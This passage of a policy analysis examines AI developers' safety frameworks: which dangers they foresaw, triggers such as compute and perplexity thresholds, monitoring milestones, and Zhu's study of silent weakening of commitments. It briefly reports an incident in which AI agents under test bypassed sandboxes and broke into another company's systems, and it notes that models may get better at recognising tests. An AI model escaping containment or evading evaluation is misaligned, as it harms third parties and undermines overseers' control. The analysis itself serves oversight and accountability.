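Developers have also reached different decisions about manipulation from much the same information. In a May 2025 footnote, Anthropic recognised the potential risks of highly persuasive models, but it left them out of its commitments because it thought the capability wasn't yet well enough understood. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its main framework a month earlier, but later included harmful manipulation in a separate document it wrote for regulators. Google DeepMind did set a threshold for manipulation.

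The main difficulty with manipulation is measuring the risk. A developer can run an experiment to test whether a model changes people's minds, but it is much harder to say what result would indicate a risk of severe harm, and harder still for an outsider to show that the developer got this wrong. Manipulation is therefore mostly a danger that was foreseen but cannot be verified. Google DeepMind's decision shows that a company can still write a threshold for manipulation, though people may disagree about when a model has reached it.

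### How the cases divide

Only one case, the small gap described in the first section, was clearly unforeseen. When Anthropic set its threshold for automated research, it overlooked that research could speed up without speeding up overall progress.

| Case | What the developer had written | What happened | Type of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's later safety levels | A promise to define each level before training models at the level below | Anthropic dropped the deadline in 2025 and restructured the policy in 2026 | Foreseen but left undefined |
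| Less careful rivals | In 2023, a refusal to treat their models as an excuse | Anthropic made its strongest commitments depend on competitors | Foreseen and found too costly |
| Anthropic's ambiguous thresholds | Capability levels, with a warning that testing was difficult | Anthropic couldn't tell whether some models had crossed them | Foreseen but unverifiable |
| Cyber capability at Anthropic | A description and possible responses, but no threshold | Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview, probably at its own discretion | Foreseen but left undefined |
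| Safeguards for Astra | A threshold, and a rule to halt until safeguards were ready | OpenAI slowed development and wrote the safeguards | Foreseen but left undefined |
| The Hugging Face incident | A warning about models that bypass sandboxes, with few duties during testing | Agents broke into another company's systems | Foreseen but left undefined |
| Manipulation | Different treatment by three developers | Google DeepMind added it in 2025 | Foreseen but unverifiable |
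| Faster research without faster progress | A threshold that didn't address the case | Anthropic amended the text | Unforeseen |

Some of these labels are debatable. Anthropic's later levels became a problem of cost as well as definition, and the Hugging Face incident could be called unforeseen if OpenAI's warning about sandboxes is considered too general. Long safety frameworks also mention many dangers, so a reader who knows what happened can usually find a sentence that seems to predict it. Asking whether the drafters could have written a useful duty at the time reduces this problem, but still requires judgement.

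Eight cases are far too few to show how common surprises are. Even if they were a random sample, finding one unforeseen case among them would give a 95% confidence interval for the true share from under 1% to about 53%. Most of the cases also come from two companies that publish a lot about their policies, and several are closely connected, so the sample is not random.

The sample also leaves out unforeseen dangers that nobody has discovered yet, while it includes foreseen dangers as soon as a developer writes them down. The true share of unforeseen dangers is therefore likely to be higher than the table suggests. A single unforeseen danger could also do more damage than all the recorded cases together, so the number of cases is a poor guide to how much developers should prepare for surprises.

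Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves, which have reasons to describe their gaps in a flattering way. After an accident, they may call a neglected risk "unforeseen", and when critics find something missing, they may call an oversight "intentional". Older documents help to check such claims. For example, Anthropic's 2023 policy confirms that the company left the later levels open on purpose, so readers don't have to rely on its 2026 explanation.

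The Hugging Face incident is harder to check. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. They focused mostly on 7 to 13 July, so the account of the warnings in May and June depends largely on OpenAI's own report. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, also points to matters that OpenAI had still not disclosed.

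Despite these limits, the cases suggest that unforeseeable dangers are not the main reason frameworks have failed. In seven of the eight, a developer had already described the problem but lacked a duty to address it, a reliable way to measure it, or the willingness to accept the downsides of acting. The cases can't show that the next serious danger will also be one a developer has described in advance. If developers published dated lists of the dangers that their staff proposed but their drafters left out, outsiders could check after the next incident whether anyone had foreseen it.

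## Can harm be predicted and verified when its cause is unknown?

A promise to keep risk low, whatever its source, is most attractive for dangers that nobody has described. But someone must be able to estimate how much harm a model is likely to do, and someone with the power to stop the developer must be able to verify when the risk is too high. The irrelevance theorem assumes that the harm can be estimated and relies on a mechanism to verify the risk, but both estimation and verification are in doubt for AI.

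### Forecasting without a threat model

Insurers price losses without knowing what will cause them. A company that insures houses has decades of claims from similar houses, so it can estimate next year's claims quite well, even though some will come from accidents nobody has thought of. AI has no comparable record of catastrophes, so forecasters have to rely on judgement.

A threat model breaks that judgement into estimates that a critic can examine separately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten groups a year try to make a pathogen, and that an AI model raises each group's chance of success from 0.01% to 0.1%. The annual chance of an attack then rises from about 0.1% to about 1%. A critic can question the number of groups or test how much the AI model helps. Without a threat model, a critic has only the final figure and can examine little besides the forecaster's reputation.

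Forecasts of harm from AI differ widely. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports the results of a 2022 tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran for specialists and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting world events. The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The gap remained even though the participants had months to argue with each other. The two groups would therefore disagree about whether a promise to keep the risk below 1% had been broken.

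The tournament's short-term forecasts haven't settled who was right. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so in July 2025. The institute's later review found that both groups had underestimated AI progress, but found no clear link between forecasters' accuracy on such questions and how much long-term risk they saw.

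Forecasters can make this kind of mistake even when they have a threat model. In another of the institute's studies, biosecurity experts put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. They raised it to 1.5% assuming AI could match a top team of virologists on a hard test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most of them didn't expect this before 2030, but testing in 2025 suggested that OpenAI's o3 model could already do it, so by their own reasoning they should have been using the higher figure.

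Models often surprise their developers too. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki writes that it was not at all clear in advance which abilities would appear at which stage of improvement.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei argues that the size of the risk from AI depends on what developers and governments choose to do, and he rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of the dice with fixed odds. Maskin and Tirole's parties don't need fixed odds either, but they must agree on how their investments change the odds. With AI, people disagree about this. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi accepts that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems, but objects that Amodei asserts his wider claim more than he argues for it.

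Maskin conceded in 2002 that people may be unable to forecast their payoffs, and his theorem doesn't help those who can't. Judging by the record so far, AI developers are in that group, at least for severe harm from unknown causes. They may still be able to compare risks they can't measure. They can reasonably expect a model far more capable than any before it to be more likely to cause unexpected harm than a slightly improved version of an old one, even if nobody can say how likely. A developer can use such a comparison to decide when to be more careful, but not to show that it has kept the risk below 1%.

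### Biology's "zone of ambiguity"

Verification is difficult even for biological weapons, one of the most thoroughly studied threats in the field. Anthropic says its models are in a "zone of ambiguity" because its quick tests can no longer show whether the models pose this risk.

A quick test for dangerous models becomes less useful as more harmless models pass it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model in ten is dangerous and that 95% of dangerous models pass. If only 10% of harmless models pass, a pass raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to 51%. If 80% of harmless models pass, a pass raises it to only about 12%. Failing the test would still be reassuring evidence about a model, but capable models no longer fail it.

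Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards despite its doubt. A company can do that on suspicion, but a regulator that wants to force an unwilling company to do so will usually have to show evidence, and the quick tests don't provide much.

Better evidence requires watching people work in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices, held between June and August 2025. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use language models from that period. Both groups attempted five tasks that together represented the work of producing a virus from its genetic material.

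Among people with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without AI. From the pooled results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

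This is some evidence against a dramatic effect, but only four people in one group and five in the other completed the full sequence. By a rough calculation, the result is compatible with AI lowering the completion rate by ten percentage points or doubling it by raising it seven points. Depending on what they wanted to show, people could cite the main result as evidence that the models were safe or the cell culture result as evidence that they were dangerous.

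The trial was also out of date when the researchers published it in February 2026, about six months after the laboratory work ended, because developers had released stronger models by then. Such trials are slow because organisers have to recruit and supervise volunteers and wait for cells to grow, whichever model they are testing. To apply the result to a newer model, a regulator would have to guess how much difference the improvement makes, which is what a trial is supposed to measure.

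Faster trials wouldn't be enough for an unknown danger. The researchers could choose their five tasks because they knew what kind of attack they were worried about.

### Triggers based on training compute

Some triggers need no threat model because they depend on a measurable quantity that tends to rise with dangerous abilities. The simplest is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53 covers models above 10²⁶. The idea was already popular when developers began writing safety frameworks. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that an international authority inspect any project above a certain level of capability or of resources such as compute.

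A compute threshold has advantages for an enforcer. A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, and large numbers of chips are hard to hide. If a training run above the threshold produces an ability nobody expected, the model will already be subject to the duties the law attaches to that much compute.

The threshold becomes less useful as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency triples every year, a developer can match a model that took 10²⁶ operations with 10²⁵ about two years later. SB 53 counts the compute a developer uses for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after the main training run, but neither law counts the compute a model uses to answer a question, so a model that improves by reasoning for longer moves no closer to the threshold.

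Legislators also disagree about where to set the line. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council of science advisers, claims that Anthropic is lobbying Congress for a threshold of 10²⁵, according to OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*. He says the most advanced models take about 10²⁷ and argues that the lower figure would mainly burden smaller companies, including start-ups that adapt somebody else's open model. Sacks opposes the proposal, and his account of the lobbying is one side of a dispute. By his figures, the leading models are far above both existing legal thresholds. Crossing a threshold determines which developers have duties, but it gives no warning that one leading model is unusually different from the last.

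A repeating trigger can do this better. Under its 2024 policy, Anthropic carried out a comprehensive assessment after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which also accounts for better training methods, or after six months of accumulated post-training improvements. The six-month rule covered reasoning and other gains made after training without anyone having to measure them. Anthropic had previously used three months, but found that staff spent so much time running tests that they couldn't improve them. The weakness was in the assessment itself, which mostly measured how close a model was to dangers already on the list.

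### Doubling the rate of progress

One way to reach Anthropic's threshold for automated research is for AI capabilities to improve at twice both the rate the company would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling and that progress will accelerate further if the trend continues.

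In Anthropic's example of the doubling, a developer in an ordinary year might use three times as much compute and make its algorithms three times as efficient, which multiplies effective compute by 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81, so a developer that fits two years of progress into one increases effective compute 81-fold. An 18-fold increase, though twice the ordinary 9-fold, would be only about 1.3 years' worth of progress.

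In the example, if the supply of chips still only triples, better algorithms have to provide the remaining 27-fold increase, which means three ordinary years of algorithmic progress in one. Anthropic warns that doubling researchers' productivity is not the same as doubling the rate of progress.

In principle, this trigger covers gains from any source. If reinforcement learning or longer reasoning made models improve twice as fast, the overall measure would show the change, provided it included the affected abilities. The trigger could also work before anyone knew what the faster progress would lead to. But it doesn't cover a dangerous ability that appears while progress continues at its usual speed, or a sudden acceleration caused only by more chips or staff.

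It is also hard to verify whether the threshold has been crossed. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer. That sounds like what the threshold was meant to detect, but applying it requires measuring the speedup and identifying its cause. METR later gave a range of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, which on the scale of Anthropic's example would be anything from a 17-fold to a 729-fold increase in a year.

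### Perplexity

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki proposed a different measure, perplexity. Language models learn by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in a large body of text. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about tokens in text it hasn't been trained on, so a lower score is better. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. OpenAI publishes the logarithm of perplexity. The table shows perplexities calculated from OpenAI's figures, assuming they are natural logarithms.

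| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI links to this level |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.48 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Below 2.23 | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 2.14 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Further major abilities, not yet known |

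The last row is the kind of indescribable contingency Tirole wrote about. Pachocki expects models to gain important new abilities in that range, but he doesn't know what they will be and says OpenAI may not be testing for them. He wants developers to agree on a limit they won't cross until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring AI behaviour.

Measuring perplexity would reveal some surprises that a compute threshold misses. If a developer finds a much more efficient way to train, its model's perplexity improves even if compute doesn't change. In thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus gives this as a reason to prefer perplexity to compute alone, although he isn't sure it is the right measure.

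The largest gap is in what happens after this first stage of training. OpenAI acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning doesn't improve a model's perplexity, though it makes the model much more capable. thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar scores. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training and reasoning. A limit based only on perplexity would have almost entirely missed one of the biggest changes in the technology so far.

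Comparing scores between companies is also difficult because log-perplexity is the average error per token, and companies use different tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens. If a model's total error on a passage is 900 and its tokenizer splits the passage into 1,000 tokens, its log-perplexity is 0.9. An equally good model whose tokenizer splits the same passage into 900 larger tokens scores 1.0. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi notes a concern that the published graph may not correct for this. Measuring error per character would fix this particular problem.

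Infocom, citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's figures come from its own internal code, which outsiders can't use to check them. A shared limit would need a shared test, and developers would have an unusual reason to manipulate it. Companies normally want high benchmark scores, but a company close to the limit would want its model to predict the test badly, and might do so by leaving similar text out of the training data.

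Nobody knows the lowest achievable score either, because some text is inherently unpredictable. Suppose a model improves from 0.76 to 0.70. If the lowest achievable score is 0.3, the model has eliminated 13% of its removable error. If it is 0.6, the model has eliminated more than a third. OpenAI expects small improvements near the lowest achievable score to bring larger gains in intelligence, so equal changes in the limit might change the risk by different amounts.

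PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports two outside objections. Microsoft's AI chief says different labs' scores aren't directly comparable, which OpenAI accepts. Google DeepMind researchers say a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate. The second objection is true but matters less here, because Pachocki wants to use perplexity as a warning of unknown abilities, and an inaccurate model can still have dangerous abilities.

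| Trigger | Surprises it could catch | Surprises it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compute thresholds in law | New abilities from very large training runs | Gains from more efficient training or longer reasoning |
| Anthropic's 2024 testing schedule | Abilities that show up in regular tests, including late gains | Dangers the tests don't look for |
| Doubled rate of progress | Effects of rapid acceleration through automated research | Dangers that appear at the usual pace |
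| Perplexity limit | New abilities from larger or better pretraining | Gains from later training, tools or longer reasoning |

The triggers have different gaps, so a combination would work better than any one of them. For example, a perplexity limit together with an assessment every few months would cover both better pretraining and later improvements. OpenAI proposes using perplexity alongside other measurements.

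### Who would act on a warning

A trigger still needs a response that makes sense when the danger is unknown. OpenAI proposes requiring better monitoring. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, took up the proposal. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before going beyond each limit, and the first limit would depend on whether they could reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

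Monitoring is a good choice because it could help against many dangers. But Pachocki expects current methods of checking a model's behaviour to get worse in the same range where he expects the new abilities, partly because models will be better at recognising tests. The evidence that a developer is ready to cross the limit may therefore be weakest when it is most needed.

The proposal also lacks the details a rule would need. Pachocki didn't set a first limit or a date. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, adds that he didn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. Altman and Brockman left open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments might play.

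Amodei's proposals, published the same day as theirs, cover enforcement in more detail. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that he wants legislation that would let authorities block the release, training or internal use of a model that poses an unacceptable risk. They could also halt work on a model that had reached a certain level of capability without safety and security to match. These powers would provide the enforcer that promises about outcomes lack, but the authorities would still have to judge which risks are unacceptable from the same ambiguous evidence that developers have now.

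Another of his proposals would require a developer that finishes a substantially more capable model to wait about 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation. The regulator could extend the wait. Nobody would have to predict a specific harm or prove that one was likely. Even if AI eventually cut the time needed to build a model almost to nothing, a new model could contribute to its successor only about four to six times a year, which would give people time to find out what was unusual about each one.

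The regulator would still need to decide which models were substantially more capable. The wait also wouldn't prevent a developer from releasing the model or using it for other work, and some dangers might take longer than 90 days to find. Anthropic is testing a 14-day version, which would allow up to 26 rounds a year. It has also postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January at the earliest, extending its recent caution from releases to development.

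Some critics consider this approach too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's Not Enough to Stop Danger of Superintelligence* (2026) quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. A ban would remove the need to estimate how much harm such a system might do, but somebody would still have to recognise one before it was finished, probably with measures like these.

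### Evidence that would settle the question

OpenAI's prediction about the next range of perplexity scores can be tested. Before a model reaches that range, developers could record which abilities they expect and what they would count as a surprise. An independent body could then measure several companies' models on the same unpublished text. If surprises were more common after a large improvement in perplexity than over similar periods without one, the case for a shared limit would be much stronger. If most surprises came from later training or longer reasoning, the limit would need a different basis.

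In biology, researchers could repeat the same trial with each major generation of models and compare the results with those of the quick tests. After several rounds, they might find a quick test that reliably predicts how much a model helps novices in the laboratory. Regulators could then use that test without waiting for another trial. If researchers found no such test, regulators would have to act on ambiguous evidence or act too late.

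Forecasts of harm from unknown causes are harder to check, but forecasters could start with smaller incidents. Before each major release, they could state the chance that the model would cause an incident above a certain size in a way its developer hadn't listed. After enough releases, they could check whether such incidents happened about as often as predicted. Accurate forecasts would support outcome promises about harms of that size.

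They would provide much weaker support for promises about catastrophes. To be 95% confident from experience alone that an annual risk is below 1%, a regulator would need about 300 years without a catastrophe, assuming the risk stayed constant. For the limit of one in ten million that Buhl and colleagues use as an example, the regulator would need about 30 million years.

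## Can a developer be kept from rewriting its own promise?

Outsiders who can't tell how dangerous a model is may still be able to check whether its developer did what it promised, but that check is of little use if the developer can change the promise first. The dispute in contract theory also depends on whether the parties can change the terms later. Maskin and Tirole showed what parties can achieve if they can commit not to renegotiate, while Segal, as well as Hart and Moore, showed how little a detailed contract adds if they can't. In both cases, a party needs the other side's agreement to change the terms, whereas a developer can usually rewrite its framework alone.

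### What consent would add

In the earlier example, a model has an unlisted capability with a 2% chance of causing $50 billion of harm, of which the company would bear a tenth. Suppose the company has promised to wait until it has safeguards, and waiting costs it $0.4 billion. If it drops the promise, it saves that amount but takes on an expected cost of $0.1 billion, for a gain of $0.3 billion. Everyone else loses $0.9 billion on average. If the company needed their consent, they would ask for at least $0.9 billion, which is more than it would gain, so it would keep its promise. If waiting cost $1.4 billion, the company would gain $1.3 billion by dropping the promise and could afford to compensate them.

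| | Waiting costs $0.4 billion | Waiting costs $1.4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Company's gain from dropping the promise | $0.3 billion | $1.3 billion |
| Average loss to everyone else | $0.9 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Result if others must consent | Company keeps the promise | Company pays, say, $1.1 billion and drops it |
| Result if the company can amend alone | Company drops it and pays nothing | Company drops it and pays nothing |

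The public can't bargain with a developer like this, so promises have to be enforced mainly through reputation. Suppose that openly dropping the promise would cost the company $0.5 billion in lost trust. It would keep the promise in the first case and drop it in the second, as under a consent rule, but without compensating anyone. If there is only an even chance that anyone will notice, the expected cost falls to $0.25 billion, and the company drops the promise in both cases. A good excuse has the same effect, since people may forgive half of what they would otherwise have held against the company if it blames a surprise and they can't tell whether the surprise was real.

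Any clause that lets a developer respond to new circumstances can therefore also give it an excuse to weaken its commitments. In 2025, OpenAI wrote into its Preparedness Framework that it may adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risks, told Fortune that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Because the clause includes a specific condition, readers can at least check whether it has been met, which they could not do with a general appeal to changed circumstances.

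### Who can change the text

Anthropic and OpenAI have different internal procedures for amending their frameworks.

| | Who proposes changes | Who decides | Who else is involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board | Board consults the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Reviewed by the Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI leadership | Board's Safety and Security Committee oversees leadership |
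| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Safety Advisory Group, executives and several senior staff | Legal department runs the process and determines which updates are required | Safety and Security Committee and the board of OpenAI Ireland see material updates |

Anthropic's Board has to hear the Trust's opinion but can ignore it. OpenAI presents material updates of its Frontier Governance Framework to the two boards "for oversight", a phrase that leaves unclear whether either board could refuse an update. Giving the process to lawyers makes sense for a document about legal duties, but it is less reassuring for anyone who hopes the document will go beyond those duties.

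Anthropic's amendments have become much more frequent.

| Version | In effect from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First policy |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Fewer prescribed tests and a longer interval between assessments |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes; research threshold split in two |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | More kinds of insider excluded from the level 3 security standard |
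| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Complete rewrite |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer research threshold; company's freedom to pause made explicit |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Trust can request external reviews and approves the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Research threshold revised again |

The company revised the policy four times in its first 29 months, counting the rewrite, and then four more times in 134 days. Version 3.4 appears to be the latest. Such frequent changes make the policy harder to use as a standard. For example, the current research threshold was only four months old when METR reported on Anthropic's pace of progress in November. Frequent changes are not bad in themselves, however, and version 3.2 gave real powers to the people with the least to gain from a release.

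OpenAI has the opposite problem. It has published only two versions of its Preparedness Framework since 2023. It announced a rewrite in August 2026 but does not seem to have published it by the end of November. It has described stricter practices elsewhere. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines for the safety documentation OpenAI thinks developers should need before continuing any major reinforcement learning run, and said the company was working on a framework to codify them. Until it codifies these practices, OpenAI could abandon one described only in a blog post without amending its framework or noting the change in a changelog.

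### Changes that readers don't hear about

Reputation can restrain a developer only if people know what it has changed. In *Silent Revision* (2026), Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, measured how much of this people can learn from the developer's own account. Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks, a total of 43 framework files and nine companion documents. Seven of the developers had published more than one labelled version. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments across them.

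A commitment here is any statement in which a developer commits itself to a practice, whether it uses "must" or only "may". A change is material if it affects what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who carries it out, how strongly it binds, what the developer will disclose or what happens as a result. Rewording a sentence without changing its force isn't material.

Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the developer's changelog or announcement would learn of each material change. If not, the change is "silent", though not necessarily secret, since a patient reader could usually find it by comparing the two versions. On the strict reading, a change is silent unless the changelog or announcement shows both that the commitment changed and in which direction. On the lenient reading, a change is silent unless the general group of commitments affected is identified. For example, Microsoft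 used to promise a discussion every six months of how to improve its framework, and now promises one at least every twelve. Its changelog records this as "adjusting" the update cadence, without giving the direction, so the change is silent on the strict reading but not on the lenient one.

Developers had published some account of the revision for eight of the twelve pairs. Of the 392 material changes in those eight, 64% counted as silent under the strict reading and 30% under the lenient one.

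| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | Strengthened | Added | Silent (strict) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 version | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% |
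| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% |
| xAI, four revisions | 43 | 23 | 22 | No account |

Across all twelve pairs, 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. This figure excludes the 173 commitments that developers added. Including them lowers the share to just under half.

Weakenings were also silent more often than strengthenings, at 70% against 52% on the strict reading. This was true in seven of the eight pairs, though in one the gap was only two percentage points. On the lenient reading the rates were nearly equal, at 33% and 30%. So developers were about as likely to leave out a weakening entirely as a strengthening, but more likely to describe a weakening vaguely. Zhu doesn't infer that they meant to mislead anyone. The people who write changelogs may be more interested in new measures.

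Some of the unannounced changes matter a great deal for unforeseen dangers. In 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, which had been the policy's main provision for threats the company didn't yet understand. Zhu found no mention of this in the company's account. In 2023 OpenAI promised to keep enabling external research and government access when it released models. By 2025 only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation remained, and none of the twelve items in OpenAI's changelog mentioned this change.

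The study also traces the loosening of Anthropic's pause commitment back to October 2024, when the company replaced its general promise to pause with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place immediately. Zhu classes this change as silent. A narrower promise to pause training survived until February 2026, when Anthropic openly announced that it was giving up such commitments. Most of the criticism was about that announcement, which came sixteen months after the first change.

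A long explanation doesn't necessarily address every change. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words but, on the strict reading, didn't address two thirds of the changes, while Google DeepMind addressed about half of its version 3.1 changes in 358 words. Developers that listed more changes separately tended to address a larger share of them, although eight pairs are too few to be sure.

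The best remedy is a redline, a copy of the text with every edit marked. Anthropic has published one for five of its revisions, but not for the 2026 rewrite, where readers needed it most. Anthropic described version 3.1 as two minor updates and some smaller edits for style and clarity. Zhu traced this revision separately and found five material changes, four of which weakened the policy. All five were visible in the redline, but Anthropic's description didn't mention two of them, one about how it uses internal feedback on its Risk Reports and the other about which models a Risk Report has to cover.

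### How far to trust the figures

Zhu was the only human who coded the data. Claude models did the first round of coding with Zhu's codebook, repeated it three times and later recoded the disputed cases. Two other Claude models checked a sample of fifty. Anthropic makes Claude, so its models were coding its own policy along with its competitors'. The results show no obvious sign of bias towards Anthropic, since its two revisions were among those with the highest shares of weakenings. Without those two revisions, the overall share falls from 75% to 67%.

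The coders agreed well on whether a commitment had changed, but less well on whether the developer had announced the change. On that question, the two models that checked the sample scored about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreement was over whether an announcement was full or partial. When Zhu reviewed the disputed cases, the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, but the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, so the lenient rate depends heavily on judgement.

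The results also depend on what is counted as one change. If a changelog covers three related changes with one vague line, they count as three silent changes. When Zhu counted whole sections of a framework instead, the strict rate fell to 49%. Zhu also classed any commitment that became stronger in one way and weaker in another as weakened. Without these mixed cases, the share of weakenings is 70%. None of these choices reverses the main findings. There is no comparable figure for other industries, so nobody can say whether developers are unusually bad at reporting changes.

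The most important limit is that Zhu measured the direction of each change, not whether it was justified. A developer that learns a test is useless should drop it, but Zhu would count that as a weakening. In principle, the 75% could all be sensible corrections.

### What the law requires

California gives large developers 30 days to justify a material change, and the EU Code gives signatories five business days to send the AI Office an update. The Code also requires a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. OpenAI has promised a changelog with justifications within 30 days for material updates to its Frontier Governance Framework, and Anthropic has made a similar promise for its compliance document. Zhu notes that Anthropic has withdrawn the first three versions of that document from its website, so readers can see the list of changes but can't check it against the old texts.

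Zhu argues that a developer can satisfy both laws with a general description that leaves readers to find the changes themselves. Californian law doesn't define a material modification either. On the strict reading, 60% of changes were silent in the three revisions before the law took effect in January 2026, compared with 67% in the five since. The sample is too small to show that the law made no difference, but it offers no sign of improvement. Zhu proposes that developers should have to list every material change to a commitment and its direction. A redline alone would not quite do this, because it marks trivial and important edits the same way.

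Neither of these duties gives an outsider the power to block a change. The developer decides first and explains afterwards. A regulator might object if the new text fell below what the law requires, but this would not protect promises that go beyond the law, which are the ones a company under pressure is most likely to drop. The law may also lead companies to weaken some promises. Microsoft said it halved the frequency of its reviews to align with its regulatory obligations. Outside evaluators can report a change, but they can't block it either.

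Courts may still penalise a developer for what it promised before amending its framework. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident under the state's general laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges, among other things, that OpenAI assured the public that its tests ran under strict control and constant oversight when they did not. A claim like this concerns what the company told people at the time, so rewriting the framework later would not be a defence.

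The case could also test whether a developer can defend itself by appealing to surprise. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented", while Bonta calls it "entirely foreseeable". Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The state's claims are still allegations, and if it wins, developers could respond by promising less, which would be an unwelcome side effect.

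### Making retreat harder than improvement

A developer could bind itself further without waiting for a legislator. It could let staff tighten the framework at once but delay any loosening for, say, 90 days after publishing a redline. Anthropic could also require the Trust's consent for a loosening, where it now requires only consultation. Either rule would leave the company free to respond quickly to a new danger. Somebody would have to judge whether an amendment tightened or loosened the framework, and Zhu found 54 changes that did both, so the rule should treat a mixed change as a loosening. The company could repeal the rule, but the repeal would have to be subject to the same delay or consent.

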